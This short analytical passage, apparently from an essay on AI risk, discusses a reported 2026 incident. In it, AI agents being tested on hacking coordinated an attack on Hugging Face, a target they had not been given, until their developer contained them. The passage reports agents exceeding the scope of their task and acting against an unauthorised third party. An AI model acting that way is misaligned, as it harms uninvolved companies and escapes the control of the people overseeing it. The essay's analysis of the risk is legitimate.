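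Hundreds of AI agents coordinated an attack on a real company without instructions to do so, and their developer took a week after it ended to identify them. By outside estimates, the agents were trained with less than a hundred times GPT-4's compute. Anyone who had planned to start work on containing AI agents when much larger models arrived would have started too late for this attack.

The break-in also shows a limit to Narayanan and Kapoor's reassurance. Slow adoption gives society time to adapt to tools that companies choose to use, but it did not protect Hugging Face from agents that were still being tested.

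The episode is much weaker evidence about catastrophe. The agents had been asked to hack as part of a test, and they hacked a target they had not been given. This harmed one company, and OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it had identified them. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused some of its training for two weeks. Nothing in the episode shows that agents of this kind could cause deaths on a large scale or resist a determined effort to shut them down.

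A single incident at one scale also doesn't show how the danger changes with compute. A model trained with a million times GPT-4's compute might be far better at breaking into other companies' systems, far more reliable at staying within its limits, or both.
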